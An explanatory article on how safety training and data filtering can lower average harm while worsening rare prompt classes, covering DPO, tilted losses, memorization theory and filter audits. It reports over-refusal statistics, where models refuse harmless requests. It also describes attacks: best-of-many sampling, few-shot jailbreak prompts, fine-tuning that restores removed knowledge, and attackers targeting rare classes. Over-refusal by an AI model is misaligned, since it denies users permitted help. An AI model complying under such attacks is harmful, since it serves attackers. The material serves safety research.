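# When safety training improves average behavior but worsens rare cases

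## How an average can improve while rare cases get worse

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Developers usually judge the result by an average, such as the share of harmful test prompts that the model complies with. That share can fall while the model gets much worse on some small class of prompts, because a small class adds little to an average. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues more generally that strong average performance can conceal rare, severe failures. In a pilot for a larger survey, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

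One suspected cause is ordinary data cleaning. Several common methods discard or play down the training examples that a model fits worst, on the assumption that they are probably mistakes. Often they do have a wrong target answer or a wrong preference label, and the model may do better without them. But some are correct and merely unusual, such as a harmful request in a seldom-used language paired with a proper refusal. A model that never learns from such examples may fail when a similar request arrives. These failures can worsen the tail, the statistical term for the small share of cases with the worst outcomes.

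### The stages of training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, in a stage called pretraining. Developers filter that collection before training begins. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the collection used for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model. Outlier removal happens at this filtering stage, and deletes data that a person or classifier judges unusual, low-quality, harmful or wrong.

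The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. Developers may also remove examples at this stage. For Beam's safety data, one model wrote several candidate responses with the safety policy in view, and another discarded those that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) used lighter filters, each pass removing between 0 and 1% of most sources. Loss truncation is another way to remove examples. It leaves the data set unchanged but ignores, during training, any example whose current loss is above a cut-off. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the SFT data for Beam's safety model, so any unusual kind of safety example was even rarer.

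In preference training, the model learns from two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Some preference labels are wrong. Robust loss functions reduce the damage from these errors, often by limiting the influence of examples the model fits poorly. Developers can also use them in SFT.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a fixed rule, a judge model or a reward model, which is a separate network trained to predict preferences. Hard-example pruning, which removes examples because they are difficult for the model, is easy to find at this stage. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues ran a strong model 16 times on every candidate problem and dropped those it failed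 every time, because such problems are often ambiguous or mislabelled. Their data covered mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, but no safety prompts. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a selection method that, throughout training, skips mathematics prompts on which the model has little or no success. *JT-Safe* (2025) includes safety tasks in its RL data and concentrates that data on "challenging yet tractable" problems. Reflection AI instead dropped the safety tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably.

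The order of training stages varies somewhat. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses SFT, then preference training, then RL with automatic checks. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses RL against a reward model instead of training on a fixed set of preference pairs, and Beam's safety model went from SFT to RL.

### Loss and the DPO margin

Loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. In SFT, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the desired answer, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A high loss means the model fits an example badly, but we can't tell from the loss alone whether the example is wrong or just rare.

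Preference training needs a loss for pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the widely used one, known as DPO. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀:

margin = β × ( log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

loss = −log σ(margin), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The margin measures how strongly the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The constant β sets how firmly training keeps the model close to that starting model. Before the first update the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 at a margin of 2 and rises to 2.13 at a margin of −2, where the model has moved toward the rejected answer.

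Each pair's influence on the next update is weighted by σ(−margin). This weight is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at −2, so a pair that the model ranks backward gets about seven times the weight of one it has learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. The weighting helps when the label is right but pushes the model hard in the wrong direction when it isn't, so some robust losses weaken it.

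### Attack success and over-refusal

Safety evaluations often measure attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) calculates it by averaging the probability of a harmful answer across prompts, so the rate is itself a mean.

An attack's measured success depends heavily on the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The higher score used the best of 392 responses per prompt, while the lower used a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that if two systems each fail half the time, a judge that is 80% accurate on both could put one's failure rate at 0.60 and the other's at 0.46, because it overcounts failures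 in the first and undercounts them in the second.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question. A model can over-refuse and also comply with harmful requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of benign prompts on one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of toxic ones.

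Training can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. During RL, Beam's safety model improved by 8.3% in relative terms at refusing harmful requests and got 10.5% worse at complying with harmless ones. A later merging stage reversed about half of the gain and most of the loss. The finished model's headline figure, 88.9% of harmful requests refused or redirected, is an average over conversation turns and harm categories.

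### Four ways to summarize the same list

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, work with a more basic quantity, the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. That is the per-query harm probability. Suppose a developer knows it for ten harmful prompts, seven in ordinary English and three in a rare encoding, before and after a change in training:

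- English, before: 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 8%. After: 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4%.
- Encoded, before: 3, 4 and 38%. After: 1, 2 and 48%.

| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm probability | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| 90th percentile | 8% | 4% |
| CVaR, worst 20% of prompts | 23% | 26% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 85% | 83% |

The mean is the sum of the ten values divided by ten. A quantile is a cut-off in the sorted list. The 90th percentile, for example, is the value that nine of the ten prompts do not exceed. Here it falls from 8 to 4, because it depends on the ninth prompt and not on how bad the tenth is. CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is the average over a stated worst fraction. The worst fifth of ten prompts is two prompts, so CVaR rises from 23 (the average of 8 and 38) to 26 (the average of 4 and 48). Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group does worst. If a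 harmless answer counts as correct, accuracy on the encoded prompts falls from 85% to 83%, because their average harm rises from 15% to 17%.

CVaR needs no labels for the groups. Worst-group accuracy does, and someone has to have thought of the right group in advance.

These summaries also rank some real models differently. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts with a composite measure of harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts (3.78 against 3.50). The gap is modest, and the paper's resampling tests could not separate some neighboring models, so the reversal is better treated as an illustration than as a judgment of either model.

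*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that an image classifier with standard training averaged 95.3% accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but only 44.9% on the worst group. The usual average weights each group by its size in the training data, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains, so a small group barely affects it. Over-refusal also varies across groups. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of benign prompts on a hate-speech benchmark, but 16.3% of those that referred to Jewish people.

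### Rare prompts and rare answers

The word "tail" can refer to two things in a language model, and a test may cover only one of them. The input tail consists of unusual prompts on which the model often fails. The output tail consists of unusual answers to a single prompt, which may be an ordinary one. A common prompt with a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer looks safe in nearly any test, but if a million users each sent it once, about 100 would receive harmful answers.

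CVaR can be applied to the worst prompts or to the worst responses to a single prompt. Abhishek and colleagues use the worst 5% of prompts, while *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training objective based on the worst fraction of responses to one prompt. Many evaluations sample only one response per prompt, so they largely miss the rare bad responses that repeated sampling can reveal.

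The average chance that a malicious prompt succeeds can stay the same while the chances for individual prompts change. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 malicious prompts on two Llama 2 chat models and raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random. The average chance of success on one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance fell for many prompts and rose for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. The experiment didn't change the models' training, but a training change could shift the probabilities in the same way.

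### An example with 10,000 prompts

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 prompts, 9,900 are common and 100 are rare. A change in training cuts the failure rate on common prompts from 2% to 1%, or from 198 failures to 99. On rare prompts, the rate rises from 10% to 60%, or from 10 failures to 60. Total failures fall from 208 to 159, so the overall failure rate falls from 2.08% to 1.59%.

A larger test set with the same mix would only make the improvement look more certain. The 99th percentile would also miss the worsening in rare cases if every prompt has exactly the failure rate of its class, because 9,900 of the 10,000 prompts now have a failure rate of 1%. But CVaR over the worst 1% of prompts would rise from 10% to 60%, and worst-group accuracy would fall from 90% to 40%.

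The result depends on the share of rare prompts in the test:

| Rare prompts in the test | Overall failure rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.01% | 1.06% |
| 1% | 2.08% | 1.59% |
| 2% | 2.16% | 2.18% |
| 5% | 2.40% | 3.95% |
| 10% | 2.80% | 6.90% |

The average stays the same when the gain on common prompts exactly offsets the loss on rare ones. If the gain is 1 percentage point and the loss is 50, this happens when rare prompts make up 1/(1 + 50), or about 1.96%, of the test. The average improves below that share and worsens above it. In a test with 2% rare prompts, the average would worsen by only 0.02 points, which nobody would notice.

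When test designers choose their prompts, they also set this share, often without meaning to. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after fine-tuning on school mathematics, was safer than its starting point on one benchmark and less safe on another, so the choice of prompts reversed the conclusion. An attacker who discovers the rare class can also set the share by sending only prompts from that class, and the model then fails 60% of the time.

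A milder version of the pattern has appeared in safety training itself. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tuned three models on 5,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled safe, then used a classifier to score the harmfulness of one response to each of 700 harmful prompts. For Qwen-3.5-4B, the share of responses above the harm threshold fell from 43% to 35%, while the 90th percentile of the harm scores rose slightly, from 0.707 to 0.738. In the other two models, the worsening was already visible in the share above the threshold, which rose from 43% to 55% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuning did not drop examples for being hard to fit, so such a step cannot explain the Qwen-3.5-4B result. The paper also proves that a limit on average degradation does not rule out frequent failures.

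An experiment can show that the cleaning methods are responsible only if it compares training with and without them and measures common and rare cases separately. Such experiments need to establish when removing or down-weighting hard-to-fit examples produces the pattern in the 10,000 prompts.

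## Why wrong examples and rare valid examples look alike to a training algorithm

Outlier removal, loss truncation, robust losses and hard-example pruning all, in effect, give each training example a weight that falls as the example's loss rises. Removal, truncation and pruning give a weight of 1 to examples they keep and 0 to examples they drop. Many robust losses lower the weight gradually.

The methods differ in when they set an example's weight. Outlier removal fixes it before training, often from a separate classifier's score, so the comparison holds only as far as that score tracks the loss. Loss truncation recalculates the weight during training, and an ignored example can be used again if learning from other examples lowers its loss. Since wrong and rare examples can both have a high loss, all four methods can give both less weight.

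### Tilting the average

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied a training objective that can either play down badly fitted examples or emphasize them. Ordinary training minimizes the mean loss. Their version minimizes this instead:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log( mean of exp(t × loss) )

The number t is called the tilt. As t approaches zero, the formula turns into the ordinary mean. A very large positive t makes it approach the largest single loss, and a very large negative t the smallest. Differentiating the formula gives the share of each update that goes to example i:

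weight of example i = exp(t × loss of i) / sum of exp(t × loss) over all examples

Suppose there are three examples, with losses of 0.1, 1 and 5:

| Loss | Probability of the desired answer | Weight at t = −1 | Weight at t = 0 | Weight at t = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 70.7% | 33.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 37% | 28.8% | 33.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 33.3% | 97.5% |

A hard cut-off at a loss of 4 would give the same three examples weights of 50%, 50% and 0%. Setting t = −1 also gives the last example a weight close to 0%.

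When t = −1, each example's weight is proportional to the probability the model already assigns to the desired answer, because the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability and exp(−loss) recovers it. Training then maximizes the mean probability. Doubling the last example's probability from 0.7% to 1.4% barely changes that mean, although it lowers the example's loss by 0.69. In ordinary training, this would count as much as any other reduction of 0.69.

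Ignoring badly fitted examples works well when they are random mistakes. Li, Beirami and colleagues corrupted 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier got 71.9% of test images right with ordinary training and 76.8% with t = −2, which reduces the influence of badly fitted examples. When they corrupted 80% of the labels, the figures were 28.4% and 45.5%. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so their losses stay high. But in a small synthetic test where most of the data were wrong in a consistent way, the same method could fit the errors.

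A positive tilt does the reverse. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) proves that raising t above zero never increases the largest training loss and never decreases the mean training loss. The proof covers models such as linear and logistic regression. Neural networks don't satisfy its assumptions, as the paper acknowledges, so the evidence for them is experimental.

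*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) provides theory for negative tilts. It bounds the gap between the tilted loss on the training data and the mean loss on new data, including when noisy outliers contaminate the training data. Because the bounds concern the mean, a model could satisfy them and still do badly on a small class of inputs.

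### Feldman's long-tail theory

Neural networks often fit nearly all of their training data, including examples that look like mistakes. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proposes a reason why this can be the best thing to do.

The theory treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, divide by species and by whether the bird is close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common but many are rare, so a sample will contain some of them exactly once. Feldman calls those examples singletons.

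If nothing else in the data reveals a singleton's label, an algorithm can get it right only by fitting that one example. Feldman calls this memorization and measures it by comparing training with and without the example:

memorization = P(correct on the example, if trained with it) − P(correct on the example, if trained without it)

Whether memorizing is worthwhile depends on how common the subpopulation is. If it makes up about one in n of all cases, learning its label improves accuracy by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, learning the label improves accuracy by almost nothing. But both kinds appear once in the sample, so the algorithm can't tell them apart.

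In an example from Feldman, half of all cases come from 500 subpopulations that each have a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other half come from 500,000 subpopulations that each have a frequency of one in a million. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 684 singletons, examples that are the only one sampled from their subpopulation. Roughly 184 of them come from subpopulations that together make up 18.4% of future cases, while the other 500 come from subpopulations that make up just 0.05%. An algorithm that ignores singletons has to guess on that 18.4%. To avoid guessing, it must fit all the singletons, including the 500 that are nearly useless.

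Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each singleton that the algorithm fails to fit:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of singletons it gets wrong

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the sample. In the illustration it is about 0.27/n. Feldman also calculates τ for a Zipf distribution, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only examples from their subpopulations. In a task with two labels, an algorithm that does no better than guessing on the singletons would have an error rate 4 percentage points above the best achievable rate of 8.5%.

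The argument extends to data with some wrong labels. As long as a singleton's given label is more likely to be right than any other label, the best strategy is still to fit it, even though this means fitting some wrong labels too. Not fitting it reduces expected accuracy in proportion to how much more probable the given label is than the next most likely one. When a wrong label appears in a well-represented subpopulation, neighboring examples reveal the right answer, so memorizing the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm.

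The theory rests on several assumptions:

- Each subpopulation has a single correct label and doesn't overlap with the others.
- The algorithm doesn't know in advance which subpopulations are common.
- For many singletons, the rest of the data doesn't settle the label.
- Fitting one example changes the model's predictions across that example's subpopulation. Feldman proved this for certain linear classifiers and argued that neural networks are likely to behave similarly.
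- Future cases come from the same mixture as the training data.

The extra error from not fitting singletons also depends on how subpopulation frequencies are distributed. Feldman proved that this error is negligible if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, even when the sample contains many singletons.

Some of these assumptions fit safety training poorly. A prompt has many acceptable answers, and a language model has already learned a great deal from pretraining before safety training starts. Attackers also break the last assumption, because they can choose to send only prompts from a rare subpopulation.

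### Experiments that removed memorized examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. To estimate memorization, they trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained on a given image with those that weren't. Measuring memorization directly would have taken millions of runs, because it requires retraining many times without each image.

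On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, about 32% of training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, so the useful images in the group improved accuracy more than the bad ones reduced it.

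A narrower experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Feldman and Zhang searched for memorized training images that each had a large effect on some particular test image. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on a single training image. They then retrained without the training images in these pairs, which were at most about 2% of the training set:

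| Test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 dependent ones | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so accuracy on the other 91% of the test set hardly changed. This is strong evidence that a small removal can concentrate its damage on a few cases. However, Feldman and Zhang chose the 888 images because they depended on the removed ones, and a rare group picked in advance might lose much less. Some of the strongest pairs were also near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, though more than 80% of the pairs were less closely linked.

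Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran similar tests on text with DistilBERT, a small language model. On a collection of film-review sentences, removing the 30% with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. Removing the most memorized examples also lowered accuracy more than random removal on two other text tasks. The most memorized reviews tended to be mixed, such as one that praises a film's "tremendous promise" before condemning it. Among negative reviews in the top tenth for memorization, 35.8% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23.2% for all negative reviews. In a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, one of the most memorized examples required the model to connect "keyboard" with "piano", a pair that appears only twice in the training data.

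Zheng and Jiang estimated memorization with influence functions, an approximation that avoids retraining. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a review of memorization research, reports that such estimates often poorly match the results of actual retraining in deep networks. Zheng and Jiang's accuracy figures don't depend on the approximation being exact, because they retrained after each removal. But they measured only overall accuracy, so their results can't show how much of the drop in accuracy fell on rare cases.

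These experiments matter for data cleaning because some filters test for almost the same property that defines a memorized example, which is that a model usually gets it wrong unless it has trained on it. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) describes Confident Learning, which flags an example as an error when a model trained on other data confidently predicts a different class. The model could easily be confidently wrong about a mixed review full of praise. The method would not flag an example that merely leaves the model unsure, so requiring confidence should spare some rare examples.

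Using a different model as the filter may not help much. Feldman and Zhang found that several network designs memorized largely the same images.

None of this work involved safety training. Overall accuracy also fell in the CIFAR-100, ImageNet and film-review experiments, so they support the claim that rare valid examples are useful, but not that removing them can improve an average. The average can improve only if a filter also removes enough wrong examples.

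### A filter applied to 100,000 examples

Safety data contains enough wrong labels to make filtering attractive. Zhu et al., in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, found label errors in an average of 6.16% of examples across 11 datasets used to train harmless language models.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 examples, of which 5% are mislabelled and 2% are rare but valid. A loss cut-off removes 90% of the mislabelled examples, 70% of the rare valid ones and 4% of the rest. These figures are invented, except for the 5% mislabelling rate, which is close to the error rate Zhu et al. found.

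| Kind of example | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Rare and valid | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Other valid | 93,000 | 3,720 | 89,280 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,620 | 90,380 |

By the usual measures, the filter did well. It cut the share of wrong labels from 5% to about 0.6% and kept more than 90% of the data. But only 47% of the 9,620 examples it removed had wrong labels. It also removed 1,400 of the 2,000 rare examples, whereas deleting the same number of examples at random would have removed about 190.

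A spot check might not reveal the problem. Someone who read 100 of the removed examples would typically find about 47 wrong ones and 15 rare valid ones, and could easily mistake the valid ones for errors because they are unusual. Reading 100 of the remaining examples would be even less informative, because it wouldn't show what had been removed.

Moving the cut-off doesn't solve this, since a more lenient cut-off keeps more wrong examples along with more rare valid ones. A better score would help. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that large pre-trained models found label errors far more precisely than a simpler classifier built on word vectors. If a better model still removed 90% of the wrong labels but only 20% of the rare valid examples, the developer would lose 400 rare valid examples instead of 1,400.

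### Three conditions for harm in the tail

Losing rare examples doesn't always make a model worse on rare cases. The expected damage is roughly a product of three numbers:

extra failures = rare cases in use × share of them whose kind has vanished from training × rise in failure rate when a kind vanishes

Suppose a model receives a million requests, and 1% are of rare kinds. If filtering removes 70% of those kinds from the training data, and the failure rate on the removed kinds rises by 30 percentage points, the model fails 2,100 more times (10,000 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the cleaner data also lowers the failure rate on the other 990,000 requests by half a percentage point, that prevents 4,950 failures. Total failures fall by 2,850, while the failure rate on rare requests rises by 21 percentage points.

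The harm occurs only if wrong examples and rare valid examples have overlapping losses, the rare cases matter in use, and the model can't learn to handle them from other data.

The overlap in loss is greatest for singletons. Usynin and colleagues describe mislabelled examples as statistically indistinguishable, at training time, from useful examples of rare subpopulations. This is true within Feldman's model, but outside it a developer may have information besides the loss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier work for treating atypical and erroneous examples as one category, and discusses measures that might separate them. Two of these are how much separately trained models disagree about an example and how far accuracy drops under small adversarial changes to the input. Valid rare examples are supposed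 to score low on both. The overlap in loss is still one reason methods that keep only small-loss examples can fail.

Rare cases can matter because together they are common, because a single failure does serious harm, or because someone seeks them out. Feldman's measure of how much a rare example matters counts only frequency. A developer who used it to decide which examples to keep would undervalue examples of rare requests for dangerous help.

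The last condition, that no other data teaches the rare cases, depends on how many examples there are of each kind. Suppose the 2,000 rare examples in the filtering example belong to 20 kinds with 100 examples each, and the filter removes each example independently with a probability of 70%. Every kind would almost certainly keep some examples. With 400 kinds of five examples each, the chance of a kind losing all five is 0.7^5, or 17%, so about 67 kinds would disappear. With 2,000 kinds of one example each, about 1,400 would disappear. Real filters probably eliminate whole kinds more often, because examples of the same kind tend to have similar losses and would often be removed together.

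A model can also learn a rare case indirectly, from other data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class, Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs in which a test image relied strongly on a particular training image. The same might be true of some safety behavior in language models. If a model has learned to refuse a harmful request in English and understands the same request in a seldom-used language, it may refuse there too, even if a filter deleted every example in that language. Whether it does has to be tested, and this is probably the least certain step in applying these results from image classifiers to safety training.

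### When removing wrong labels helps rare groups

There is also a good case that cleaning the data helps with rare cases, because wrong labels can do the most damage where there are few right ones. One wrong label among five examples of a rare kind is 20% of the training data for that kind, while one among 5,000 examples of a common kind hardly matters.

Li, Beirami and colleagues tested this on HIV-1, a biological dataset with two classes. In one version, the rare class had one example for every 20 of the common class. They then randomly reshuffled the labels of 30% of the examples. At that ratio, reshuffling makes about 29% of the rare-class labels wrong, but only about 1.4% of the common-class ones. Accuracy on the rare class and overall was as follows:

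| Training method | Rare class, clean labels | Rare class, noisy labels | Overall, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.3% | 24.0% | 83.1% |
| Robust loss (generalized cross-entropy) | 50.3% | 32.4% | 84.9% |
| Robustly regularized risk | 62.2% | 5.1% | 79.2% |
| Two-level tilting | 83.6% | 77.8% | 90.0% |

With ordinary training, label noise cut accuracy on the rare class by more than half. The robust loss recovered part of that drop and also raised overall accuracy. When the labels were clean, it did not reduce accuracy on the rare class.

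Robustly regularized risk, a form of distributionally robust optimization, gives more weight to examples the model fits badly. It helped the rare class when the labels were clean but reduced accuracy on that class to almost zero when they were noisy. A developer who wants to protect rare cases therefore can't simply switch from downweighting badly fitted examples to upweighting them, because wrong labels would gain influence along with the rare examples.

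Two-level tilting did much better by treating the two problems separately. Within each class, it used a negative tilt, which gave less weight to examples that the model fitted badly compared with others in the same class. Across classes, it used a positive tilt, which gave more weight to whichever class the model was handling worst. The method needs a class label for each example. In safety training, someone would first have to identify and label the rare kinds of prompt, and a kind nobody had thought of would not be protected in this way.

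## Removing outliers before training

A developer filters a data set by scoring every item and deleting those on the wrong side of a chosen threshold, then trains on the rest. The score can come from a word list, a classifier, a language model judge, or measurements taken inside a model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter, which they built to produce language models that know little about biological weapons. To build a word list, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on related biology. Any pretraining document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which estimated the probability that the document contained the unwanted knowledge. They deleted documents above a set probability. About 92% of pretraining documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computation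 used for training.

The choice of threshold depends on whether the developer would rather lose harmless documents or miss dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to lose harmless ones, so their stricter filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged. This removed 9.36% of documents in the last stage of pretraining. Adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96%, which means the classifier labeled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless.

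Filters also differ in what they look for, and this affects which rare examples disappear.

### Quality and toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models, most of them on differently filtered text. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

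Their toxicity filter used Perspective API, a classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments. It scores text from 0 to 1, and a lower threshold deletes more:

| Delete text scoring above | Text kept | Average change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on heavily filtered data wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognizing toxicity. They fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing recognition, but this did not make up for the missing text. On every recognition test, the best model was trained on data from an inverse filter, which deletes the least toxic text.

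Removing whole sources had a similar effect. Books contain more profane and sexual text than most sources, and leaving them out reduced both the generation and the recognition of toxic text. Recognition scores fell by 0.8 and 0.5 points on two test sets, but by 1.6 and 1.5 points on two adversarial ones. These differences are small and may be partly due to chance, but they suggest that recognizing the harder cases depends more on training on such text.

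The quality filter gave a clearer example of the average improving despite a loss in one category. Its classifier favored text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Deleting the text it rated lowest improved average question answering by 0.7% to 2.5% at all four thresholds, but worsened performance on questions about books by 2.2% to 6.7%. The strictest threshold, which deleted more than half of the text, improved the average by 0.7% and worsened performance on book questions by 6.7%.

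This result was not predictable from the scores, because books rank among the highest-quality sources. The quality filter also made the models generate more toxic text. These results concern general pretraining, and Longpre and colleagues did not test whether the models refused harmful requests.

### Dialects and identity terms

Some filters delete far more of one group's language than another's. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. One filter they examined is the list of obscene and sexual words used to clean C4, a popular collection of web text. By their counts, the list shrank the collection by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but removed 37% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American Language, cutting them from 447,032 to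 280,604.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts.

However, the classifier that sorted the texts was unreliable. Native speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the C4 documents that it rated more than 90% likely to be in the dialect. Many of the documents it picked out were lists of search terms or musicians' names. In a separate test on text from known sources, most filters scored transcribed conversations higher than tweets or song lyrics. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to the kind of text rather than the dialect.

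*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared how four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that screen prompts and answers once a system is in use) handle mentions of gender and regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a word list of sexual terms accounted for most of the difference between groups. It flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people, and 61.4% of those mentioning women, compared with 47.3% for men.

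The word list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, while two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. A filter that considers some context can evidently treat the same sentences very differently. The comparison doesn't control for topic, though, and sexual advertising on the web may explain some of the gap.

All three guardrails also flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often than mentions of cisgender people and men. Developers can use guardrails to clean fine-tuning data, so the same groups could lose examples twice.

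Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One of these, flagged by a toxicity classifier, described how doctors examine warts. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not an estimate of how often filters are wrong in general.

Both audits show that common filters remove some kinds of language more than others. Neither audit trained a model on the filtered text, so they can't show whether such a model would handle harmful requests in those kinds of language any worse.

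### Dangerous knowledge and harmful behavior

The biology filter deliberately removes a rare kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, then asked them multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. On questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, accuracy fell from 43.2% without filtering to 34.7% with the stricter filter, compared with 25% for random guessing. General abilities hardly changed. With the milder filter, for example, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 44.7% on a broad knowledge test and rose from 55.2% to 55.8% on a commonsense test.

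The main benefit of filtering was that the missing knowledge was hard to restore. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material.

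The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, so the filter offered no protection against this attack. Circuit breaking blocked it, and combining circuit breaking with the filter worked better than using either alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether removing other harmful text works equally well. They compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models from earlier work by Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They attacked both with few-shot prompts, which show the model several harmful requests with compliant answers before making a new harmful request. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to these prompts on average, and it was only slightly better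 at resisting harmful fine-tuning.

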